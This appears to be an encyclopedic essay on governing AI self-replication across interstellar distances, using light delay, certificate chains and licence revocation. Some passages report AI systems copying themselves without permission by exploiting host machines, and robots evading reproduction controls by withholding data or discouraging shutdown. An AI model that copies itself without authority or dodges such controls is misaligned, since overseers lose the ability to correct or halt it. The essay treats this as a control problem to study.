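# Light-speed delay and the control of AI copying across interstellar distances

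## Master versions, copy authority and three kinds of unity

The control of AI copying across interstellar distances is a theoretical problem about civilizations that consist largely of artificial minds. Because an AI is software, such a civilization could grow by copying. Whoever chooses which AIs to copy also chooses, over time, what the civilization becomes. One authority might hold that power on a single planet, but holding it across several stars is harder. Nothing travels faster than light, so a question and its answer take at least two years for every light-year between the parties. Nobody has built such a civilization or tested a way of governing one, so the literature consists of arguments and models from philosophy, evolutionary biology, astrophysics and distributed computing (the study of how separate computers keep a common record).

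The reason to control copying is natural selection, which acts on anything that reproduces with heritable differences that affect how well it reproduces. Software that copies itself can meet these conditions quickly. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) pointed out that a digital mind's offspring needs no time to grow up, so a population could double in days or less. Resources can't keep pace, because even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains territory only polynomially, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Sooner or later the copies compete, and the variants that multiply best take over. Bostrom worried that the winners might have lost whatever made the civilization worth having, such as play, friendship and perhaps consciousness itself, because none of it helped them multiply. He presented this as a possibility that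 nobody has good grounds for ruling out, not as a prediction.

One response is to let AIs work but not reproduce. The civilization keeps a protected original, the *master version*, and makes every working AI directly from it. A working AI, or *instance*, may learn and specialise for its job, but nobody may copy it. When it finishes or fails, the civilization retires it and makes a new one from the master. *Copy authority* is the recognised power to decide what to copy, how often and in which version.

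### Germ cells and body cells

Animal reproduction follows a similar rule. A mutation in a person's liver cell can spread through the liver and kill them, but their children do not inherit it, because eggs and sperm descend from other cells. By the fifteenth week of gestation, a female human fetus has set aside every cell that may become an egg, according to Biology Pages' *Germline vs. Soma*.

Biologists call the cells that can pass on genes the germline, and the rest the soma, or body. *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, by Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, defines the two by transmission alone, regardless of a cell's location or appearance. In this definition, the germline consists of lineages whose genetic information can reach later generations of complete individuals, and the soma consists of lineages whose changes last no longer than one individual's life.

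Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos review several explanations for why bodies produce vast numbers of cells that cannot found the next generation, which looks wasteful. The most general is that it limits conflict between cells. If every cell could found the next generation, a mutation that made a cell divide faster could spread even while it ruined the body. Another, the "dirty work" hypothesis, is that body cells do the jobs that damage DNA, so the damage builds up in lineages that end anyway. Volvocine algae, small green algae of which many species live in colonies, illustrate the division of labour. A colony stays afloat by beating its flagella, and it might sink if all its cells divided at once, because the beating would stop. Cells that don't reproduce keep it swimming while the others divide.

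The master design keeps changes in individual AI instances from accumulating. Body cells likewise mutate and undergo selection, as cancer shows, but the effects end when the body dies. For a calculation made for this text, suppose one instance in a million acquires a heritable change that lets it make 1% more copies per round than its rivals. If any instance can be copied and nothing else differs, the variant's descendants make up half the population after about 1,390 rounds, or under four years at one round a day. Under the master design, the same instance leaves no copies, so its change may do harm while it runs but disappears when it retires.

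The biological barrier leaks, though, and the leaks have fairly close parallels in AI. Viruses insert their genes into germ cells, and later generations inherit them. A broken-off thread of fungus can grow into a new individual. Some mutations in the growing tips of plants eventually reach the reproductive tissue. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos count anything that gets through as germline, whatever tissue it came from, and an AI civilization could apply the same test. If the authority adds a skill that one instance learned to the next master version, that instance counts as an ancestor of later copies.

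Selection can also act inside the germline. Some mutations help sperm-forming cells outgrow their neighbours but harm the children who inherit them. A civilization that tests many candidate masters and keeps the highest scorer runs a comparable risk, because it selects for high scores.

This opening is probably wider for AI than for animals. The neuroscientist Harris (2026) emphasises in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that biological mutations are random, whereas AIs that design their successors will change them in a strongly directed way. AI systems can also inherit traits that their predecessors learned, a difference from organisms that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary stressed when it presented its researchers' work on the subject. So the design removes most of the variation that selection needs by excluding everything that happens to instances.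 The remaining variation comes from decisions to revise the master.

### Why a civilization might want it, and who holds the master

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) contains the closest early statement of the design. Shulman imagined an owner who saves the state of an emulation (a software model of a particular human brain), tests it exhaustively, and then runs as many copies as the work requires. Because the copies would have different experiences and their values might drift apart, each one works for a short period before a fresh copy of the saved state replaces it. Shulman thought this could staff an army, a police force or a bureaucracy with billions of workers of known and matching loyalties.

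There is also an economic argument, because the owner can save an emulation at its most rested and alert and never employ a tired one. Shulman also wanted the workforce to improve, through what amounts to selective breeding confined to the template and controlled by the owner. The owner would train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next template from the best, and delete the others.

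Bostrom considered preventing unwanted variants from arising at all, but judged this hopeless as a main strategy. Checking each copy against the original could make copying errors negligible, but minds also change by growing, learning and combining with one another, and a society that stopped all of this would stagnate. Bostrom preferred to change the conditions of reproduction so that the types a society values are also the ones that thrive. The master design is best understood as an extreme case of this second strategy. Instances may vary as much as their work requires, but they have no descendants, so no variant can become more numerous by reproducing.

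A fault in the master, however, appears in every instance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control AI reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), an answer to a critic who thought them too alarmed about how near the danger is, they argue that even breeding can go wrong. Testers of a very complex AI can only observe how it behaves, and a limited number of observations may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. With a single master, the civilization would have that failure in every copy.

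The design also assumes that somebody controls the master. In an animal, development determines which cells become eggs. But an AI instance is a capable agent on a computer, and it may be physically able to copy itself without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which existing AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host machines. Copy authority therefore has to include the ability to detect and stop unauthorised copying.

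Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, describe how this might work for physical robots that evolve. Robots could reproduce only in a central facility, which would count them, cap daily production, test each new robot before release and have a "kill switch" to halt the whole process. The facility would produce deliberately varied offspring rather than identical copies of a master design, but the control over reproduction is the same. They warn that robots might get around these controls by finding another way to reproduce, ceasing to share their operating data, or becoming so likeable that the humans in charge hesitate to use the switch. To partly address the first risk, they suggest making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply the controllers hold.

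Humans currently hold a loose and divided copy authority over AI, since they decide which systems to deploy, fund and replicate. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) calls the end of that control "decoupling", and it is an open question whether AI would still behave well afterwards. The HUN-REN researchers want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", a demanding standard whether the authority is held by humans or by an AI.

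### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves the form of government open, so a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful machine could all qualify. A singleton may also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals.

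Bostrom's argument bears directly on copying. He holds that only a singleton could rein in evolution, because selection would otherwise return as competition between rival powers. Shulman likewise thought that emulations would try to form a singleton if they could manage it "before dispersal in space rendered this infeasible". He mentions dispersal only in a brief parenthesis and does not defend the claim, but the whole difficulty of controlling copying across interstellar distances is that dispersal could make a singleton infeasible.

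For Bostrom, a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. He does allow many singletons to coexist in the universe, provided they are too far apart for any causal contact. Settlements around neighbouring stars do not meet that condition, because they can exchange signals and ships, though slowly. A colony that makes its own decisions about copying therefore ends the home government's claim to be the highest agency.

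Bostrom also remarks that a singleton can exist without a central government. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count them, together with those values, as an "agency" in the broad sense his definition intends. A single moral code that spread everywhere, such as one telling its followers to favour one another, could also create a singleton. For this case, Bostrom requires that monitoring and enforcement be feasible enough that holdouts find it in their interest to join, and that the code prescribe enough to produce coordinated action across the whole society.

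The remarks are compatible because they concern different candidates for the singleton. If a colony is independent, the government at home is not a singleton, but home and colony together might still be one because they share the same values. It is doubtful, though, that shared values alone would give them the power to prevent every internal threat, which Bostrom's definition also requires. A moral code also needs monitoring, which becomes slow over light-years.

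### Command, state and goals

"Unity" can therefore mean three things, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about interstellar control. *Unity of command* means that one body decides what may be copied, how often and in which version. *Unity of state* means that all master versions are identical. *Unity of goals* means that all master versions, and the instances made from them, pursue the same ends. An ordinary government of the kind Bostrom describes depends on unity of command, while the converged civilization depends on unity of goals. The definition of a singleton does not require unity of state, though an engineer would find it the easiest of the three to check.

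Unity of state gives unity of goals only if the goal does not refer to whoever holds it. If two bit-for-bit identical masters in different star systems each aim to "secure as much energy as possible for my own copies", they are rivals, because each wants the energy for a different set of copies. Shulman saw a version of this problem in emulations, where an individual might care about its own future copies and not at all about other copies made from the same ancestor. Shulman proposed that the ancestor train its descendants to care equally about one another.

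The reverse case, in which two civilizations keep a shared purpose but lose unity of command and state, matters more across interstellar distances. A civilization at the Sun might send a master version to a star ten light-years away, with the written purpose of cataloguing living things and harming none. The new star flares often, and the radiation corrupts memory. The AIs there rewrite their master to store everything three times and run more slowly, and they decide how many copies the local energy supply can support. They don't ask permission, because the answer would take twenty years to arrive. Meanwhile, the authority at the Sun revises its own master for unrelated reasons. Unity of command is lost because two bodies now control copying, and unity of state is lost because the two masters differ in much of their code. Both civilizations still catalogue living things and harm none, and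 either could take over the other's catalogue and continue it.

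## What it costs to ask home before each copy

The simplest way to keep unity of command is to require home's approval for every copy. On Earth, an authority could approve copies one at a time with almost no delay, because light needs less than a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the planet. Between stars, the same rule is very slow. How slow depends on a few numbers, which largely determine how much authority a civilization has to give away.

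### The delays

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, according to NASA's *Our Milky Way Galaxy*, so a colony there would wait eight and a half years for an answer from Earth. *Mapping Spiral Structure on the far side of the Milky Way* (2017) reports that a star-forming region on the far side of the galaxy is 66,500 light-years away, to within about 14%, based on measurements with a network of radio telescopes. Light from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes 2.5 million years to reach Earth, according to STScI's *NASA's Hubble Traces Hidden History of Andromeda Galaxy* (2025).

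These waits seem longer to an AI that thinks faster than a person. The last column below, calculated for this report, assumes an AI that does 1,000 years of human thinking in one year.

| Where the copy is | Distance (light-years) | Question and answer | The same wait at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
| A star 100 light-years away | 100 | 200 years | 200,000 years |
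| Far side of the Milky Way | 66,500 | 133,000 years | 133 million years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

At that speed, delays are long even within the solar system. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so an AI close to the Sun would wait the equivalent of eleven days for a reply from Earth.

A colony can switch its instances off until the answer comes, so none of them has to experience the 8,500 years of waiting, and a stored master version loses nothing in that time. But the colony's surroundings keep changing, and copy authority covers replacement instances as well as new colonies. Suppose the colony at Proxima Centauri retires one instance a day and must ask Earth before making each replacement. It would have about 3,100 unanswered requests at any moment, and the work of each failed instance would go undone for eight and a half years.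 Any sensible authority would instead allow the colony a set number of new instances a year and leave the details to whoever is there.

Another way to make the delay feel shorter is to slow everybody down. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) describe how an entire civilization might live on ships travelling at almost the speed of light, where relativity makes clocks run slow compared with the rest of the galaxy. If clocks ran 10,000 times slower, a trip across the Milky Way would take less than a human lifetime for those on board. Reiss and Feng calculate that a civilization using the full power output of one star could do this. An AI could get much the same effect with far less energy by running its programs more slowly.

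Slowing down works only if everyone does it. A colony that kept its clocks at normal speed would live through 10,000 years for each year its slowed-down government experienced, and could spend all of them building and copying. Reiss and Feng see a related danger from outside, since hostile civilizations can arise in what would seem a short time to the slowed travellers.

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that delay rules out central government between stars. They say a common culture depends on coordination and the threat of coercion, and that both fail once signals take a large part of a lifetime, or longer than a culture takes to change. They conclude that an interstellar Napoleon could rule no farther than one "light-lifetime". Their evidence is mainly an analogy with Europe's overseas colonies,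 which developed their own cultures and which the home powers in some cases held only through expensive military force.

The point about lifetimes does not carry over well to AI, because a ruler made afresh from the same master version could keep giving consistent orders for a million years. But the point about cultural change gets stronger. If human culture changes noticeably in a century, minds running 1,000 times faster might change as much in five weeks. In five weeks, there is time for a question and answer only within about 18 light-days of home, a small fraction of the distance to the edge of the Sun's comet cloud. Regularly replacing instances from a fixed master would slow the change, though it's hard to say by how much.

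### Barlow's directed probes

The mathematician Barlow (2012) was more hopeful. In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, he proposed exploring the whole galaxy with spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination, while Earth stays in charge throughout.

Each probe in the scheme is a collection of machines. Robots survey the new system and gather raw material, and a slow assembler turns the material into parts for a large factory. The factory makes more robots and assemblers and launches them toward other stars. Barlow takes the probe's weight, about ten million tonnes with fuel, from an earlier design, and allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the launch of the probes it builds.

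Earth first sends probes to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years. At one hundredth of the speed of light (0.01c), they arrive after 400 to 2,000 years. These "Level 1" colonies, which need not have any human inhabitants, stay in radio contact with Earth, with a round-trip delay of at most 40 years. Each then launches between 1,000 and 10,000 probes to found Level 2 colonies up to 100 light-years farther out, which Barlow treats as the longest trip a probe would have a better than 90% chance of surviving. Level 2 founds Level 3, and so on. Every colony reports to the colony that founded it and takes updated instructions from it, so Earth's orders reach Level 2 and beyond only through the colonies in between.

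Barlow's scheme also includes a way to stop the project if humanity dies out or loses interest. Every 100 years the Level 1 colonies ask Earth, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, they mothball the project and tell the colonies descended from them to build no more replicators. Barlow mentions the option of letting the probes continue without an answer, but he prefers that the project stop by default.

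Colonies must wait for specific instructions after two kinds of discovery. A probe that finds complex life reports it and waits for orders from Earth, perhaps building its factory first. In the simplest version, a probe that finds an alien intelligence reports back and does nothing more until it receives instructions.

Barlow gives a formula for the speed of the frontier, the outer edge of the explored region. If h is the length of a hop, v the speed of a probe and T the time a colony needs to build and launch its offspring, one hop takes h/v years of travel plus T years of building, and the frontier advances at

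v_e = h / (T + h/v)

Each 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years of travel and 1,000 years of building, so the frontier moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed. At that rate, exploring the galaxy takes around ten million years.

That formula has no term for waiting because colonies don't ask Earth before each copy. Barlow describes the probes as directed from Earth and not autonomous, which is true of their strategy. Earth can revise the plan or call a halt, but a colony at Level 300 has standing permission to build. Earth decides individual cases only where a probe finds life or intelligence, and Barlow can accept the delay because he expects such finds to be rare. A colony on the far side of the galaxy that found complex life would wait 133,000 years for orders, while the frontier advanced by twelve generations.

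Barlow sets a deadline for silence from Earth but describes none for silence from a parent colony. If a Level 1 colony broke down, the order to stop would never reach its descendants through it, and they would go on building.

### Asking Earth every time

Suppose the civilization requires separate permission for each new colony's copies, instead of a standing permission. The following calculation, made for this report, assumes that the colonies lie on a single straight line out from Earth, that signals travel at the speed of light, and that each colony asks Earth when it arrives and builds nothing until the answer comes.

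Number the colonies 1, 2, 3 and so on, each h light-years beyond the last. Colony k is kh light-years from Earth, so its question and the answer take 2kh/c years. Covering a distance D takes D/h colonies, and the sum of all their waits is

total waiting = D²/(hc) + D/c

When there are many hops, the D/c term is tiny, so the total waiting time is about D²/(hc). Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the waiting time but only doubles the time spent travelling and building.

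| | Barlow's probes | Faster probes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe speed | 0.01c | 0.5c |
| Length of a hop | 100 light-years | 10 light-years |
| Building time at each stop | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Hops in 50,000 light-years | 500 | 5,000 |
| Travel and building, in total | 5.5 million years | 0.6 million years |
| Waiting for Earth, in total | 25 million years | 250 million years |
| Distance at which one wait equals one hop's travel and building | 5,500 light-years | 60 light-years |

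The rule makes the expansion about five and a half times slower with Barlow's probes and more than 400 times slower with faster ones. Better engineering does not shorten the wait, and shorter hops lengthen it because the probes must ask home at every extra stop. Keeping the 100-light-year hops with the faster probes brings the waiting back down to 25 million years, but travel and building would then take only 150,000 years. At 50,000 light-years from home, probes capable of half the speed of light would advance the frontier at about 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun.

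These totals are good only to an order of magnitude because they treat the stars as fixed. Wright and colleagues point out that this approximation works for fast expansion or for periods up to about 100,000 years. Over longer times the stars drift past one another and mix. They estimate that a civilization with ships as slow as today's interplanetary probes would still fill the galaxy within 100 million to a billion years, mostly because moving stars would carry the colonies around. A civilization that asked Earth before each copy would spread at about that pace, however good its ships were.

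The colonies could save some time by sending the question when they launch a probe, so that Earth considers it while the probe is in flight. With Barlow's numbers, the first 10,000 years of each wait would then overlap with the flight, but the total would fall only from 25 million years to about 20 million. Asking early saves almost nothing with the faster probes, whose flights last just 20 years. Earth would also be deciding before anyone had seen the destination up close.

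To remove the waiting entirely, Earth would have to answer much earlier still. At 50,000 light-years, it would need to approve each copy based on news that left the frontier 100,000 years before the copying began. That is nine generations of colonies with Barlow's probes and more than 800 with the faster ones. Earth would know nothing about the colony making the copy, and might not know what had become of its master version. Approving copies in advance would therefore be a form of delegation, because Earth could approve only a category of copies, and whoever was on the spot would judge whether a given copy fell within it.

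The delay is much shorter if a colony asks its parent instead of Earth. The wait is then 2h/c at every stop, however far the colony is from Earth, and the total over the whole distance is 2D/c, or 100,000 years in both scenarios. This adds less than 2% to the time Barlow's probes need and about a sixth to that of the faster ones. But a parent that can approve a copy without consulting Earth holds copy authority itself, so the total delay falls from millions of years to 100,000 only because Earth no longer controls the copying.

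I think a very patient civilization could wait 25 million years, a small part of the galaxy's age of about ten billion years, but what happens during the wait would still be a problem.

Barlow notes that an exploring civilization gains sole control of the galaxy only if no other civilization arises while it is exploring. Suppose, for illustration, that a new one appears every ten million years. Barlow's probes need 5.5 million years to cover 50,000 light-years, and the expected number of new civilizations in that time is about one half. If the probes also wait for an answer from home before each copy, the expected number rises to about three.

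The pressure from inside is stronger. At 50,000 light-years, a colony of the faster type that ignored the rule could found more than 800 generations of descendants while a neighbour that obeyed it waited for one reply. If even a few colonies stopped asking, most later colonies would descend from them, so a rule meant to prevent selection among copies would select for copies that break it.

### How late a stop order arrives

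A standing permission with a power of veto, as in Barlow's scheme, avoids the waiting. What Earth gives up is the ability to stop things promptly. Suppose a colony at the frontier, D light-years out, discovers a dangerous fault in its master version and reports it at once. The news takes D/c years to reach Earth. Earth immediately sends an order to stop, but the frontier has been moving all along, and the order has to catch up with it. The time from the report to the moment the order overtakes the frontier is

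2D / (c − v_e)

The delays below were calculated for this report and assume a frontier 50,000 light-years from home. Barlow's frontier moves at about 0.009c and receives the order roughly 101,000 years after signalling home. By then it has produced nine more generations and advanced about 900 light-years. The faster probes' frontier moves at about 0.083c and receives the order after about 109,000 years, by which time it has produced some 900 generations and advanced about 9,000 light-years.

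In Barlow's scheme, a frontier 1,000 light-years away can get a reply from Earth in about 2,000 years, well before the next generation of colonies can launch anything. Earth can learn of a fault and forbid the next round of copying in time up to a distance of roughly 5,500 light-years. With the faster probes, it can do so only up to about 55 light-years. Barlow's slow probes therefore make the scheme more defensible than Wright and colleagues' argument would suggest, at least for the first half a million years or so.

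Barlow's thousand-year grace period hardly matters beside these figures, since it is less than a tenth of one generation. The whole calculation also assumes that colonies obey the order when it comes, and withdrawing delegated authority has its own difficulties even when the message arrives on time.

### Between galaxies

Within the galaxy an answer always comes eventually, but between distant galaxies it may never come. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light sent now towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never reach it. The limit is called the cosmic event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. It contrasts this with the particle horizon, the distance light has travelled since the beginning. Astronomers can photograph galaxies that no signal sent today could reach, because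 the light in the picture left long ago.

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) studies a civilization that spreads from galaxy to galaxy. Olson measures distances on a grid that stretches with the universe, so each galaxy keeps the same coordinates as space expands. On this grid, light leaving today can cover at most about 16.6 billion light-years, however long it travels. Olson calls this limit R_max. Anything that takes time reduces the distance still available by however far light could have travelled in the meantime.

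A probe travelling a distance R at speed v, with v given as a fraction of the speed of light, uses up R/v. Each signal between the new colony and home then uses up another R. If the two can exchange exactly n signals before the budget runs out, counting each one-way message separately, the colony lies at a distance R_n that satisfies

R_n/v + nR_n = R_max

and therefore

R_n = vR_max / (1 + vn)

Olson calls n the degree of conversation. With n = 0 the colony can be founded but can never report. With n = 1 it can send one message home, and with n = 2 it can also receive a reply. The farthest colonies of all lie at R_0 = vR_max. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the final civilization that has at least n signals is

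(R_n/R_0)³ = 1 / (1 + vn)³

For n = 1 this equals one half when v is about 0.26, so at that speed half of all colonies, by volume, can never tell home that they have arrived. As v approaches the speed of light, the share that can report falls to one eighth, because R_1 approaches half of R_0 and a sphere of half the radius holds an eighth of the volume. The colonies outside that smaller sphere are founded so late that the expansion of space keeps their signals from ever reaching home.

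Slower probes leave a civilization with a much smaller region in contact with home. At 0.26c, the colonies that can report lie within about 3.4 billion light-years, compared with 8.3 billion near light speed. But the faster civilization also has a region out of contact with home that is even larger than the region in contact.

A rule that every colony must ask home before copying requires two signals, the question and the answer, so it could work only inside R_2. That region is one twenty-seventh of the volume near light speed and a little over a quarter at 0.26c. Colonies farther out would have to wait for an answer that could not arrive. Home could still send orders after them for a while, but without having heard anything from them.

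The limit does not apply to galaxies that gravity holds together, because the expansion does not pull them apart. Andromeda and the Milky Way are both in the Local Group, which gravity binds, and could exchange messages indefinitely, with each question and answer taking five million years. Olson takes NGC 300, about six million light-years away, as the nearest large galaxy beyond the Local Group, and finds that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 signals with it, or nearly 1,400 questions with their answers. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the number falls to about 70 signals.

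This all assumes the standard cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. An event horizon exists only in an accelerating universe, as *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) states, and the evidence on acceleration has become less settled. *ΛCDM* (2025) reviews results from DESI, a survey that has measured more than 20 million galaxies. Combined with other data, these results give evidence at three to four standard deviations that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, changes over time. In one extreme model that fits the survey, the acceleration has already ended. The final results of a separate 20-year survey don't quite fit the leading theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). If the acceleration did end for good, every colony could in principle report home and get a reply, though the delays would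 still run to billions of years.

Olson also asks why anyone would settle galaxies they can never hear from. Olson expects that a superintelligence that cared only about its home region would stop at R_1, because no resources or discoveries from colonies beyond it could ever get back. Expansion would continue past R_1 if each settled galaxy found its own reasons to settle the next, even if the settlers' values had changed along the way. Olson compares the founders to people who care about descendants they will never meet.

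## Handing copy authority to regions, and taking it back

If distant colonies can't ask home before each copy, home has to let them copy on their own authority. It can attach terms to that permission and try to withdraw it later. Internet engineers face a smaller version of this task, because every secure website relies on a permission that a distant authority issued and may need to cancel.

### A chain of signatures

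The basic tool is the digital signature. Whoever holds a secret number, the private key, can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed since. A *certificate* is a signed statement about somebody else's key, for example that its holder may issue certificates too. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *RFC 5280*, set out the internet's standard rules for chains of certificates. Copy authority could pass from star to star in the same way:

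1. Before any probe leaves, home installs its own public key in every master version and in every machine that can run an instance.
2. Home signs a certificate for the key of the new regional authority. It contains the terms of the grant: what the region may copy, how much, until when, and whether it may authorise others.
3. The region makes instances from its own master and signs a certificate for each one.
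4. If the terms allow it, the region certifies another region farther out, on terms no wider than its own.
5. Anybody about to run an instance, or work with one, receives the whole chain along with it. They check each signature back to home's key, and the dates and limits at every link.

Checking a certificate needs no contact with home, so it takes a moment even if home is 50 light-years away. For the same reason, untrusted parties can safely relay certificates.

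Home can also limit how far the authority spreads. Under the rules that Cooper and colleagues describe, an issuer may cap the number of further authorities below a holder in the chain. A holder with a cap of zero can vouch for end users but can't create new authorities. The "end nodes" in Barlow's scheme, colonies that build a factory and explore their system but launch no probes, would fit that description.

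Designers of AI agents have begun to borrow these ideas because agents now pass tasks on to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes forms of delegation that hold only under stated conditions, for a fixed number of steps, or until a certain date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a "transitive delegation problem" that can arise without such limits. After several hand-overs, every signature may be valid even though the final action is no longer connected to what the first party approved. For example, an agent asked to summarise documents should not inherit the power to alter them. The paper proposes preserving the chain of delegation and narrowing the authority at each step, but cautions that only a few early sources support this remedy so far.

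The closest test of regional authorities in space is a simulation in *KeySpace* (Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, 2024) of a network of satellites and ground stations around the Earth, the Moon and Mars. Checking certificates added nearly two minutes to the average connection when the only certificate authority was on Earth, and about five seconds when each part of the network had its own sub-authority, all certified by one root on Earth. Smailes and colleagues concluded that a single central authority is infeasible between planets, and the delay to the nearest star is some 100,000 times longer than the delay to Mars.

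### Four kinds of grant

Suppose a region 50 light-years from home runs 10,000 instances, each of which works for ten years before it retires. A stellar flare destroys nine in ten of them, and radiation keeps corrupting the memory of the rest. The region quickly needs many new copies and a master that tolerates radiation. A request to home would take 100 years to answer, so the region can do only what its grant already allows.

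With a *fixed quota*, the region may make a set number of copies, say 1,000 a year, which is just enough to keep its numbers steady. It recovers slowly from the flare, taking ten years, but the quota limits the damage if the region itself goes wrong, without any message from home. Over 100 years, a faulty region that kept to its quota would make 100,000 copies, while one that doubled its numbers every ten years would reach ten million.

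Quotas are awkward to pass on, however. If a region with an allowance of a million copies splits it equally among ten daughter regions, and each new region does the same, the regions created at the sixth step each get an allowance of one copy. A dishonest region could also promise the same allowance to two daughters. If the daughters were 20 light-years apart, they would need at least 20 years to find out.

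A *licence that expires* doesn't limit the number of copies, so the region can replace its losses as fast as its factories allow. The drawback is that if home stops transmitting, perhaps because its transmitter has failed, a loyal region must stop copying when the licence runs out, and its last instances retire ten years later. The region could leave a stored master and a simple radio receiver in case home resumes contact. Barlow's rule that the project stops after 1,000 years without an answer is in effect a licence with a very long term.

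The cryptographer Rivest, in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, suggests a more gradual expiry, in which a certificate is first guaranteed, then probably good, and finally expired. In the middle period, a cautious person may demand a newer certificate, while someone with little at stake may accept the old one. A region whose copy authority was in its middle period could be allowed to replace retiring instances but not to found new colonies.

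With a *licence for listed versions only*, the region may make any number of copies, but only of master versions that home has approved. After the flare it can rebuild at once, though every new copy has the old weakness. If home had foreseen the problem, it could have listed a radiation-hardened version for use above a certain radiation level. The region can keep copying without hearing from home, but it is stuck with any fault that nobody anticipated. In return, neighbours can easily check the regional master by comparing its digital fingerprint with the list. This check doesn't work on running instances, because they change as they learn.

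*Full power to change the master* solves both of the region's problems, because the region can repair the master, rebuild its numbers and carry on indefinitely without hearing from home. But neighbours who check the chain learn only that the region signed an instance, not what the region put into it, which is the transitive delegation problem in an extreme form. Home also recovers little by withdrawing the grant, because the region has a working master and knows how to modify it.

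Home would probably mix these, for example by allowing unlimited replacement from a list of versions and granting an emergency repair power that lapses after a few decades. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends much tighter controls for high-stakes work by AI agents. Permissions should last only as long as the task and sometimes require approval from a human or a third party, and a system should keep checking them and revoke them automatically. Home can't supervise like that across 50 light-years, but a regional authority can do it for the instances around it. Regions would therefore hold the strictest controls on individual instances, and home would set only the broad terms.

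### How long a revocation takes

Suppose the region's master has developed a fault, and the region copies without restraint, doubling its numbers every ten years. This calculation, made for this report, assumes that home learns of the fault from the first signals and answers immediately, and that the region obeys the order when it arrives. The news takes 50 years to reach home, and the order takes another 50 to come back. In those 100 years the region's numbers double ten times, so about 1,000 copies exist for each original.

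The growth in a region's AI population before an order arrives rises steeply with distance. At Proxima Centauri, the population would not quite double. At 10 light-years it would quadruple, and at 100 light-years it would grow about a millionfold, if local resources lasted. Every ten years that home spent deliberating would double the total again. Home could allow for this in advance by tying quotas to distance. If a region 50 light-years away may double its population only once a century, it would at most double before an order reached it.

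Expiring licences can't stop the copying any sooner. A licence from home spends 50 years in transit, so it must be valid for more than 50 years after it is issued to be useful. Suppose home sends a new licence every year, each valid for 60 years. News of the fault reaches home after 50 years, and home stops sending licences. The last one expires 110 years after the fault began. By then there are about 2,000 copies for each original, twice as many as with a prompt order to stop.

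Expiry works even if no signal gets through. Somebody who wanted to protect the faulty region could jam a stop order, but jamming renewals would only make the region stop sooner. However, a loyal region must also stop copying if home's signal fails for more than about ten years. A 100-year licence would allow for an interruption of 50 years, but a faulty region could then go on copying for 150 years and make about 33,000 copies for each original. Each extra decade of allowed interruption doubles the number of copies a faulty region could make.

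Probes already in flight are harder to recall. Suppose the region launches a probe directly away from home on the day the fault begins. Home's order passes the region 100 years later and keeps going. If the probe travels at speed v, the order reaches it at

t = 100 / (1 − v/c) years after launch.

| Probe speed | Order reaches the probe after | Distance the probe has covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 101 years | 1 light-year |
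| 0.1c | 111 years | 11 light-years |
| 0.5c | 200 years | 100 light-years |
| 0.9c | 1,000 years | 900 light-years |
| 0.99c | 10,000 years | 9,900 light-years |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because a probe in flight has no raw material and copies nothing. The risk depends on how long the probe has at its destination before the order arrives. The signal gains on the probe throughout the flight, so this time is always shorter than the original 100-year head start. A colony that takes 1,000 years to build its first offspring, as Barlow assumes, would always get the order in time, but one that needs only a few decades might not.

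### Who enforces a revocation

All of this assumes that somebody acts on the order, and experience on the web suggests that this is the weakest part of the system. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia–Pacific region, reviewed the record in *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026). Chrome, which APNIC estimates has 80% of the browser market, has not checked with issuers whether a website's certificate is still valid since 2012. It relies instead on its own short list, which had 1,081 entries when APNIC's reviewer looked, about as many certificates as a single large issuer had revoked. Many other programs do check with the issuer, but they treat the certificate as good if they get no response, so an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the request.

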